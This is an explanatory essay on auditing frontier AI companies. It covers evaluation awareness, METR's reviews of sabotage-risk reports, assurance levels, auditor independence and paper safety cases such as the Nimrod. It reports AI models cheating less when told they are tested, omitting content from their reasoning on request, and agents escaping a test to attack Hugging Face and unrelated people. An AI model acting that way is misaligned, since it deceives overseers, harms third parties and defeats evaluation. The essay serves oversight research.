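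cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, draws this distinction between recognising a test and changing one's behavior because of it. Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, up from 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. It uses a narrower definition, which counts only transcripts in which signs inside the model connect its recognition of a test to a choice it made. cheema's complaint is that Anthropic doesn't estimate how far these choices changed the results, or in which direction, so a reader can't tell how much to discount them.

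The effect can be measured, at least roughly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In some runs, peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced the newer model's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the older model's only from 57% to 53%. The work covers a single task, and peralice calls it "very tentative". Still, an inspector who saw only the runs with the extra line would have thought the newer model far more honest than it was in the runs without the line.

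Models' ability to recognize tests has already complicated a comparison between them. In the incident that led AISI to pause its tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people unconnected to its task. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they recognized the test.

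An inspector at Larkfield could adapt peralice's method. The 400 requests are easy to recognise as a test because they arrive one after another with no conversation around them. Suppose the inspector rewrites them as parts of ordinary-looking conversations and refusals drop from 398 to 384. The rewriting might have made the requests harder to spot as harmful, so the inspector runs the new versions again with a line stating that this is a safety test. If refusals rise to 397, the model is probably behaving better because of the line, and 384 is the better estimate of what users will get. If refusals stay at 384, the new wording more likely caused the drop. The method fails if the model also recognises the rewritten conversations as a test, because it will then refuse nearly everything with or without the line.

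Real conversations avoid this problem, but they are available only after release. As far as privacy rules allow, the inspector can randomly sample conversations in which users asked for something harmful and grade the model's answers.

A model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to whether it has recognised a test. When AISI's researchers told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning, recent models did this better than earlier ones, although they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the AISI post, finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often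 than the company believes.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they examined the AISI incident by simulating the original test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. An inspector who follows their advice would count a failed test in full and give less weight to a pass.

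The inspector can also rely more on controls that don't depend on the model's good behavior. A model that recognizes a test can refuse more requests than usual, but this won't change the result of a check on whether the deployment software blocks untested versions.

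## Giving the inspector access and independence

Most of the tests an inspector wants to run need the company's permission. Larkfield's board chair can refuse a surprise test, and its lawyers can stop the inspector from publishing the results. An inspector who hopes for another contract next year may not even ask to run one. The value of an audit therefore depends partly on how much the company let the inspector see and what the inspector stood to lose by reporting it.

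### Four levels of assurance

The terms "limited" and "reasonable" assurance indicate how sure an auditor is, but not what the auditor looked at. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which link the auditor's confidence to the length of the work and the depth of access:

| Level and length | Main access | What the auditor can catch | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
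| AAL-1 (limited): weeks to a few months | One system through its ordinary interface, with safety filters on or off; an organisation chart; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Most of what the company states about itself |
| AAL-2 (moderate): months at least | Some of the internals of several systems; decision and computing records; interviews across departments | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, and rules that staff ignore in the areas examined | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor |
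| AAL-3 (high): several years | Everything, including model weights, training data and internal messages about safety | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4 (very high): continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and inspections of hardware and buildings | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has a completely new way of evading the checks |

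The auditors' methods also change from level to level. At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests, read what the company provides and interview a few key people. At AAL-2, they also repeat some of the company's tests, compare its release records with what staff say happened, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. They would also read the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. At AAL-3, auditors review major decisions as the company makes them. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, using several independently chosen teams, unannounced visits, and rewards for staff who report hidden computing.

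Auditors at the lower levels can catch careless mistakes because a company can't hide mistakes it doesn't know about. If Larkfield's staff forgot to test a few releases, the gaps are as likely to be in the files the auditor reads as anywhere else. But a company that is deliberately hiding something can keep the evidence out of those files. Suppose Larkfield secretly trained a ninth model. An AAL-1 auditor would get access to the one system under audit and a signed statement about training, neither of which would reveal the ninth model. An AAL-2 auditor might find it in the computing records, but only if Larkfield handed over the right ones.

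Even AAL-3 has limits. An engineer can switch off a safety feature in seconds or carry model weights out of a data center on a USB stick. Brundage and colleagues think it may be impossible to prove that a company has disclosed every such act.

In January 2026, they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, given investment in protecting secrets and standardising methods. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They estimate, very loosely, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. The largest developers can easily afford any of these.

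Some later work has gone deeper than AAL-1 in places. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists two exercises in which testers spent three weeks attacking a company's system for monitoring its own AI agents, one at Anthropic in March and one at OpenAI in October. The testers found new vulnerabilities both times. Each exercise was a demanding test of one control, but AAL-2 calls for months of work across the company. OpenAI's planned pilot with evaluators inside the company is probably the closest thing to AAL-3.

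### From documents to model weights

Auditors usually begin with documents, which are easy for a company to provide and which auditors can use to decide what else to request. It helps to ask for a complete list of each kind of document before choosing which to examine, because a company can leave out an awkward memo more easily than it can remove one from a numbered series.

The auditor should choose whom to interview, speak to them without their managers present, and include some who haven't seen the company's official answers. An engineer who has read that "all changes go through the safety team" may repeat it out of politeness or caution.

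An auditor can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, the auditor sends requests and reads the answers, as a customer would. With gray-box access, they can also examine some of what happens inside the model. White-box access includes the weights and lets the auditor retrain the model to find out what someone could make it do if they misused it. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to test versions without safeguards, since testing the protected model can't show how much harm it could do if the safeguards failed. The company has to promise not to keep the auditor's test requests or train on them, because otherwise the next model may have learned the answers.

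It matters who searches the logs, because an auditor who relies on an extract from the company will miss whatever the company's search missed. Anthropic's first search for incidents, for example, missed a set of transcripts. Letting auditors search the logs themselves would reduce this problem, though they would still need to know which logs exist.

Companies have good reasons to limit inspectors' access. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without its safeguards. Privacy law protects some training data, and export controls may bar foreign auditors from seeing certain information. An auditor who works for several developers could also carry ideas from one to another. Attackers also target auditors. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

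One compromise is for auditors to work under supervision on the company's premises. Another comes from company mergers, where a "clean team" reads a rival's secrets but takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. An audit firm could separate its staff in the same way. A newer option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip in which the auditor's test can run on the company's model without either side seeing the other's material. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

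The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several leading developers, favors fitting access to the purpose of each outside assessment in its early best practices. This makes sense for a single test, but in an audit, a company that alone decides what the purpose requires could keep the auditor out of an area by defining the purpose narrowly. Brundage and colleagues want an independent mediator to settle such disputes quickly. If the company still refuses access without an adequate reason, they would have the auditor draw an adverse inference, treating the refusal as evidence against the company.

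### What developers have shown METR

Most outside evaluators get the same access as ordinary users. METR has had much more, so its reviews give an idea of what an auditor can achieve when a developer cooperates.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Over about ten weeks, Anthropic shared the unredacted report and an internal team's critique of it with METR, and answered METR's questions.

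One of those answers wrongly indicated that Anthropic's training put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure is a concern because a model penalized for writing down a bad plan may learn to carry it out without writing it down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised its report. METR had fairly modest access, and Anthropic's willingness to check helped it catch the mistake.

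Detecting a lie would have been much harder. To check for misrepresentation, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, and Anthropic let it contact volunteers and other staff privately. By publication, METR had managed to interview only one employee, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's, but one interview can rule out very little.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but objected to parts of the argument, including Anthropic's confidence that the models had not recognised its safety tests as tests. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and seventeen minor ones. The final version listed three significant and nine minor issues, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the original ones. Anthropic largely agreed with the review, though it did not endorse every concern.

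The following February, Anthropic asked METR to review a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again accepted the conclusion but found the evidence thinner. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that the model could not yet work independently at a dangerous level. METR admitted it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. An auditor who has to report before a release has no evidence from public use.

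In private correspondence, Anthropic also disclosed that one experiment, which measured how well the model could complete a hidden task without attracting attention, had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. The disclosure made METR slightly less worried about that skill but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

Anthropic then revised its report. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and recommended that readers use the review of the original. Publishing both reviews is a good practice for other auditors to copy, because a company that can correct all its mistakes in private before the only published review will look as if it had made none.

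METR gave its harshest verdict in May, on Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the claim, but only because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including METR's own tests. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic had also counted a missing survey answer as a "no". For a governance auditor, the weak argument is as important as the correct conclusion, because a company that reasons this way may be wrong about its next model.

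In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three investigators, one of them from Redwood Research, learned in six days on OpenAI's premises. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and thought.

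The original plan was for two days. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data, and each time they significantly expanded and revised their findings. Until the last visit, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They could not query the main model behind the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away, and they could not search the company's systems themselves.

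Since nobody could read that much text in six days, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis but could not rule it out. Relying on the inspected company's own model made the investigation somewhat less independent, and an auditor with more time could at least have repeated part of the analysis with another company's model.

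The agreed scope left out whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how well it had investigated the attack, and what it planned to fix. A governance auditor would start with those questions. METR learned a great deal about the agents' conduct, but readers can't tell from its report whether OpenAI's controls are good or bad.

The companies also had some control over what METR published:

| Review | The company's power over the text | What the company did with it |
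|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Review before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement | Made no changes |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | Redaction, and a veto over the whole review | Had METR reword one minor point |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | Redaction of anything not public, except the general scope and terms | Removed technical details and limited quotations from the agents' reasoning |

A veto over publication is worse than redaction because readers see only the reviews a company allowed and may never learn of any others. METR wants to remove the veto from future agreements. In the meantime, Anthropic let METR say publicly that the Opus 4.6 review was under way, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared. For the Hugging Face report, METR could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important to METR's conclusions. It reported that OpenAI had not, except where the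 text noted a removal. An auditor should insist on the right to make such a statement, since readers cannot otherwise tell whether a company deleted a trade secret or a finding.

### Staff who can speak to the auditor

Six weeks after METR's report on the attack, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) links the three to the Hugging Face investigation.

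OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why they were fired. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details. Korbak said the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

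Outsiders can't settle this from the public statements. OpenAI could be right that someone broke a rule, and Korbak could be right that the rule concerned conversations he was supposed to have. A company does need to be able to punish an employee who gives secrets to an evaluator without permission.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make other staff more cautious, and the three researchers say they fear that communications about them have already discouraged open disagreement. An auditor depends on people who will say when the official answer is incomplete. If Larkfield's engineers think a candid interview could get them fired, they will repeat what management has already said, and twenty such interviews will give the auditor little more evidence than one.

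Companies can make this less likely by settling the rules before an audit begins. Larkfield could give staff a written list of what they may discuss with the auditor, and name someone outside the product group to answer questions about unclear cases within a day. It could also agree to tell the auditor and the board whenever it disciplines or dismisses someone who took part in the audit, and why. The auditor should then consider whether the other interviews are still reliable, but need not decide whether a dismissal was fair.

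### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most industries, the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who reports too many problems may lose the client. The best evidence on what happens when this arrangement changes comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors to measure their emissions every year. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan report a two-year trial with the state's pollution regulator that covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept hiring their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements. Independent engineers then repeated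 a random sample of the readings. In the second year, these auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate pollution, but about 59% actually did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much plants typically differ from the average), and the cuts came mostly from the worst polluters.

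This evidence is unusually strong because the random choice of plants makes it unlikely that the two groups differed in any other important way. But the researchers changed the assignment, the payment and the checking together, so the trial can't show whether central payment alone would have worked.

The effect is likely to be weaker in AI. An engineer can return to a chimney, take a second reading and compare it with a legal limit. Someone could check Larkfield's count of 396 refusals in much the same way, but they could not check an auditor's judgement that the release process suits the risk like this. Gujarat's regulator could also order a plant to close, which gave owners a reason to care about an honest report. Neither the White House accord nor the Illinois Act penalises a company for a critical report.

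The small number of clients is another difficulty. Brundage and colleagues note that in other fields a client threatens an audit firm's independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. A firm that audited all six companies in the White House accord for equal fees, and had no other work, would get about 17% of its fees from each, which exceeds both limits.

An auditor can lose access as well as money. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, though it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. METR acknowledged that it knew a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. Central payment would not have removed this pressure, because METR wanted future access rather than a fee. A legal right of access would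 help more, and Illinois will give its auditors one in 2028.

### Comparing the remedies

Pooled payment is the remedy closest to the Gujarat trial. Every developer would pay into a fund, and a regulator or independent body would use it to hire the auditors. A levy of 0.1% on a company with $500 million in revenue would raise $500,000, roughly the price of an AAL-1 audit. Insurers could pay instead, since they lose money if an auditor understates the risk, but some are trying to exclude AI from their policies. Brundage and colleagues recommend research on these options but do not choose one, citing limited evidence.

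Rotation limits how familiar an auditor and a client can become. US law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step down after five years, while EU law generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten. AI auditors need months to learn how a company's systems fit together, so changing firms every year would waste much of that work. Changing the lead auditor every few years would waste less, provided the firm has a second person who can lead.

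Auditors with no ties to the companies may be hard to find for now. Brundage and colleagues estimated at the end of 2025 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, with METR employing between 21 and 50 of them. Many experts also own shares in the companies or used to work there. A strict cooling-off period would exclude many of them, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who has no direct stake in the company.

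An accreditor can test whether auditors understand AI systems and audit methods, and can withdraw the credential after serious misconduct. But accreditation does little about the pressure to please a client. Arthur Andersen, for example, had all the necessary licences when it audited Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

State legislators have proposed versions of these ideas. In its 2025 form, California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and given certified developers an advantage in lawsuits over injuries. Virginia's HB 797 proposed a similar role for private verifiers. The legal advantage would encourage companies to seek certification, but also to look for the least demanding certifier. California's AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report auditors' misconduct. A register would make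 it easier to find out who is auditing whom, but a company could still choose and pay its auditor.

An overseer could address more of these problems than any other single remedy. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, which would set standards subject to government approval and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It could send a second team, with the same access, to repeat part of an audit, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the pollution readings. An auditor who expected this would have a reason to be accurate even though the client was paying. But creating such a body will probably take legislation, and the field is so small that the second team may well be former colleagues of the first.

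## How paperwork can take the place of safety work

An inspector with full access and no stake in the result can still spend the whole engagement reading documents. Critics of auditing think this usually happens and does harm. An auditor can check in an afternoon whether Larkfield has a risk assessment for every release, but may need months to judge whether the releases were safe. A company that wants a clean report therefore gains more by improving its risk assessments than by making its models safer. Its safety staff spend their days writing documents, and its managers read the clean report and stop asking questions. If the critics are right, an audited company can become more dangerous than an unaudited one, because its managers no longer feel uneasy enough to look for problems.

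### How organisations adapt to being checked

In his 1997 book *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors could seldom judge medicine or teaching directly, so they examined each organisation's own systems for controlling quality. To pass, organisations had to create such systems, with written objectives and measurable results.

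Power thought that some organisations would set up an office to satisfy the auditors while everyone else carried on as before. Larkfield would be doing this if a governance team wrote up each release after the engineers had published the model. In others, he thought, the auditors' measures would change the work. Larkfield's safety team might keep running its 400-request test, because it produces a score, and give up open-ended attempts to break the model, because a researcher who tries for three weeks and finds nothing has little to put on file.

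The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in 1977 why a gap between procedures and practice can last for years. Organisations adopt departments, plans and rules partly because regulators, investors and the public expect to see them. When the rules get in the way of the work, managers often keep the rules for outsiders to see and let staff do the job by other means. This gap is known as decoupling. Meyer and Rowan expected decoupled organisations to avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap. An auditor might therefore be suspicious of a company that hands over every policy but resists a walkthrough, though the company may only be protecting its secrets.

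Decoupling can also be harmless, or even helpful. If Larkfield's written procedure is foolish, the staff who ignore it may be making the product safer. The auditor should still record the deviation, but it is more useful to report that the procedure needs rewriting.

Lauren Edelman, who studied law and organisations, showed how companies can influence the standards they are judged by. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not spell out what employers had to do. Employers introduced anti-discrimination policies, equal-opportunity offices and complaint procedures, and personnel managers and lawyers promoted these as what the law required. Judges gradually accepted them as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. In 1998, the Supreme Court let employers defend themselves against some harassment claims partly by showing that they had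 taken reasonable care to prevent harassment. A written policy with a complaint procedure became the usual proof.

The state AI laws leave similar room for interpretation. An Illinois auditor deciding what "substantially complied" means will probably look at what other developers do. Nearly all the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 failed to specify when the company would pause development, so an auditor who judged by common practice would find nothing wrong with that omission.

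### Reassurance without information

Staff can also do their safety work sincerely and learn nothing from it. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) use "probative blindness" for cases in which safety activities provide unwarranted assurance. They find it both in past accidents and in everyday safety work. The people doing the work may not notice that the result would have been the same however dangerous the system was.

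Suppose one in ten of the releases that Larkfield's engineers propose is unsafe, and a review committee approves 95% of the safe ones and 90% of the unsafe ones. The share of approved releases that are unsafe is then

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 9.5%

The committee has reduced the risk that a release is unsafe from 10% to 9.5%. If it had approved only 20% of the unsafe releases, the risk would have fallen to 2.3%. The signed minutes would look the same in both cases, so an inspector has to find out how often the committee rejects unsafe releases, for instance by secretly submitting a few invented proposals with known faults.

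A weak committee does the most damage when managers rely on it. If they cancel a further test because the committee gave its approval, and that test would have caught half of the remaining unsafe releases, the risk stays at 9.5% instead of falling to 5%.

Expert opinion can create the same false confidence. Safety analysts often ask experts how likely an accident is, and give more weight to several experts than to one. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) points out that using more experts, and formal techniques for combining their views, makes people more confident in the analysis, and examines when such judgements are valid. Five Larkfield engineers who have never seen a model escape from a test environment could agree that the chance is one in 10,000 a year without any evidence for that number.

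Writing documents also takes time from people who could be looking for danger. Larkfield registered 240 changes last year. If the safety team spends five hours writing about each, that is 1,200 hours, about two-thirds of one person's working year. Software could record the model version, settings and scores automatically, so staff would only have to write down their reasons and doubts.

### The Nimrod safety case

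On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded a few minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that had no automatic fire suppression. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, to examine the wider causes and published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

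The Nimrod already had a safety case, a written argument that it was safe enough to fly. BAE Systems, whose predecessor companies had built the aircraft, did the first two phases of the work, and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. They finished in 2005 and treated the aircraft as acceptably safe.

The people who compiled the safety case had listed the hot pipe as hazard H73. But according to the review's executive summary, reproduced by a training company as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not reveal how many hazards remained open. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports.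 The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. The team rated H73 "Tolerable" when it later dealt with the outstanding hazards.

Haddon-Cave's main explanation is that almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. People who already believe an aircraft is safe treat a search for hazards as a form to fill in and a hazard marked "Open" as an administrative loose end. The rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 did not change the assumption that the Nimrod was safe. Years of budget cuts and reorganisation had also distracted the ministry from safety.

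The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had the best chance of noticing the mistake in the aircraft's safety case. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) says that none of them had helped to write the document and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session.

The accident is the best-known example of what Haddon-Cave calls "paper safety", but the documents were still useful because they contained evidence that the work was unfinished. A competent auditor could have found it in a day by counting the hazards marked "Open", though only an engineer could have seen that H73 was not tolerable. Haddon-Cave concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

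He recommended that the armed forces write their safety cases themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. This would help address his complaint that consultants may never have seen the aircraft and pad their documents to justify their invoices. But the ministry's own team made the final misjudgement about H73, so writing the safety case in-house would not have been enough without involving the crews.

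### What auditors look at

Haddon-Cave also found that audits of military safety cases tended to examine process rather than substance. A former railway inspector had described the same problem at the public inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash, testifying that auditors followed paper trails when they should have checked what was happening on the ground. They seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

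Inspectors can miss even false statements. *Normalisation of deviance*, in the London Review of Books, compares the Nimrod with a butcher's shop that caused an outbreak of food poisoning. The butcher's hazard plan listed quality awards the shop had never won and a physically impossible speed for cooling meat. It left out the cause of the outbreak, which was the handling of bought-in products. Environmental health officers inspected the shop and missed all of this, though they could have disproved the cooling claim with a thermometer.

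The safety researchers Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae have studied what companies correct after audits and how audits failed before accidents. In the New Zealand safety magazine *Safeguard*, Bateman summarises Hutchinson's conclusion that health and safety audits were not effective at picking up the weak signals that come before a disaster, and did more to give comfort than to identify serious problems. This fits the Nimrod case, where a duct failure on a sister aircraft was such a signal.

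Research that starts from accidents covers only the audits that failed, so it cannot show how many accidents other audits prevented. Audit reports may also leave out faults that staff hurried to fix just before the auditor arrived. A better test would compare similar sites with and without audits, or with different kinds of audit, as the Gujarat pollution trial did.

In *Safety Audits Differently*, practitioners who spoke to Hummerdal had similar complaints. They worried that audits encourage staff to create "acceptable images of work", and that well-audited projects still have injuries. The first worry is plausible. The injuries are weaker evidence against audits, because the same projects might have had more injuries without them.

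### Arguing that a system is safe

A safety case has three parts: a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects them. Larkfield might claim that its new model will not give a determined user working instructions for attacking a hospital's computers. Its evidence is that the model refused 398 of 400 harmful requests. The argument has to explain why the second statement supports the first, and here Larkfield would need several further claims, such as these:

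- The 400 requests resemble what real attackers would send.
- The model behaves the same way when it recognises a test.
- A filter stops most of the harmful answers that the model does give.

Each of these needs its own evidence, and Larkfield has none for the first two. The format is valuable because it exposes gaps like these, which a list of completed tests would have hidden.

Authors often draw a safety argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top. Haddon-Cave has seen such drawings several yards long and warns that people find false comfort in complexity. He cites Tim Kelly, a University of York researcher, who thinks the biggest trap is treating the document, rather than a convincing argument, as the goal.

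Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has the more basic objection that engineers asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, then affects which tests they run and how they read the results. Careful engineers may be at greater risk because they will have built a better argument for the wrong conclusion. Leveson would rather have engineers look for ways the system could cause harm and design against them. She has also criticized the lack of evidence that safety cases work better than other methods.

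The Nimrod is strong evidence for her view, and defenders of safety cases have mostly responded by changing the method. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid advise writers to argue that the risks are controlled and to identify where they are not, since no system is absolutely safe. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename the documents "Risk Cases" for the same reason.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who work on the safety of critical software, want authors to write down "defeaters", meaning reasons a claim might be false, and to answer each one or mark it as unanswered. In Larkfield's case, "the model may have recognised the test" would be an unanswered defeater. This helps, but authors can only list the doubts they think of, and may prefer those they can answer.

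Someone else therefore has to look for flaws in the argument. Kelly observes that organisations often have people who can build a safety case but nobody with the skill to criticise it. The closest public equivalent of such criticism in AI is METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports, which led Anthropic to correct several mistakes. An outside critic has less incentive to believe the conclusion, but may also know less about where the problems are.

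Defenders also want authors to state how confident they are. Suppose a safety case depends on ten claims, all of which must be true, and its authors are 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Depending on how the doubts overlap, it could be as low as 50% or as high as 95%. A manager who reads ten sections that each end in "high confidence" would probably not guess that the overall chance could be so low. But the 95% is an expert judgement, so Rae and Alexander's question about the validity of such judgements applies to it too.

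### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI proposed safety cases for its own training runs two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity.

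The September guidelines require checks as well as documents. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, a colleague from outside the authoring group must write a dissent report that looks for weaknesses in the safety case and independently estimates the risk. The training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to verify the arguments. If someone finds a new problem that undermines the case, such as a security hole, the company must start a prepared plan for pausing every affected run. OpenAI said in September that it was already implementing the guidelines internally and expected to keep revising them.

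Several of these rules would have helped with the Nimrod. A dissenter would have had to read the reports, and a junior manager could not have approved them alone. An open hazard might have stopped the work. The guidelines also make the senior leader of each run accountable for its safety case and include safety in that person's performance review.

The dissenter is the weak point, because they work for the same company as the people whose project may be delayed. Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, had co-led its safety-case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni call the freedom to work with outside experts without fear "itself an essential safety mechanism". Whatever the reason for the disputed dismissals, an auditor should find out who writes the dissent reports, whether their careers suffered, and whether a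 report has ever delayed or changed a training run. If nobody has used the veto, the auditor faces the same uncertainty as with Larkfield's unused exception rule.

Outsiders may provide some of the missing challenge. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes protocols for talking to employees, resolving disputes and publishing results. These assessors could test the evidence on which a safety case depends, but they would also have to look at decisions to learn whether anyone acted on that evidence.

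### When a model can write the documents

A long, well-organised risk assessment used to be weak evidence that somebody had thought about the risks, because it took a knowledgeable person a week or two to write. A language model can now write one in minutes, with a numbered hazard list and sensible-looking ratings.

If 90% of careful developers but only 30% of careless ones used to have such a document, finding one would have tripled the odds that a developer was careful. If a model lets every developer have one, finding it is no evidence of care. Auditors already ranked summaries that a company writes after the event among the weakest kinds of evidence, and these summaries are even less valuable when text is easy to produce.

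The company may also miss its own mistakes if a model writes its documents. An engineer who has to explain in writing why 400 English requests are enough may realise that they are not. If a model writes the explanation instead, it will probably find a plausible reason, and the engineer may never notice the problem. A developer might even use its newest model to draft that model's safety case, which would be unwise if the model's honesty is still in question.

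Inspectors could also once spot documents that nobody had read by their errors, often a contradiction between two policies or a paragraph copied from another company with the wrong name left in. An AI model can fix these errors without anyone reading the document more closely.

Fabricated detail has already appeared in assurance work. In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of its fee for an assurance review of the computer system behind the country's welfare penalties. The report cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte had used a language model for some of the work. The government department had already accepted and published the report when an outside academic who knew the literature noticed the false citations. This single case involved a consultancy's references, not a developer's safety claims, but it shows that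 a professional firm and its client can both accept fluent text without checking it.

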